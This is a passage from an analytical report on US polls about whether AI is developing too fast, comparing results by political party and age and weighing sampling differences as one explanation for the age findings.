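| Gallup, 2025: keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| YouGov, May 2026: too fast | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| YouGov, July 2026: too fast | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026: too fast | 76% | not given | 54% |

AP-NORC's 22-point gap between the parties is too large to be explained by chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be around 7 points if each party made up about a third of the sample. Trump's opposition to a slowdown and concern about China may both have influenced Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans considered competing with other countries more important than Democrats did. But the parties largely agreed on keeping AI under human control, so they differ more over speed than over whether AI needs controlling.

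It is unclear whether a similar gap now exists on a pause. In Bryson Gillette's ranking of the approaches each group supported most, an immediate pause was not among the top three for Democrats, independents or Republicans. All three groups gave more support to forms of regulation.

The age results conflict. In YouGov's May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Bryson Gillette also found that people who opposed developing advanced AI under current conditions tended to be older. But Ortutay and Sanders, discussing the speed of development, report that people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 and over. In the Fox News survey, voters under 30 were also more likely than those aged 65 and over to prefer a careful approach.

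Sampling may partly explain why the polls differ on which age groups are more cautious. AP-NORC and Fox News, which found younger people more cautious, drew random samples from a recruited panel and a voter file, respectively. YouGov used its opt-in panel, and Bryson Gillette partly used an online panel. Morning Consult also used an online panel in 2023, when it found that older people were the keenest on a pause. Young people who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology. However, the pattern rests on only a few surveys with different questions, and Fox News mentioned China, which could have appealed more to older voters. A pollster could test the explanation by asking both kinds of sample the same question about a pause in the same week.
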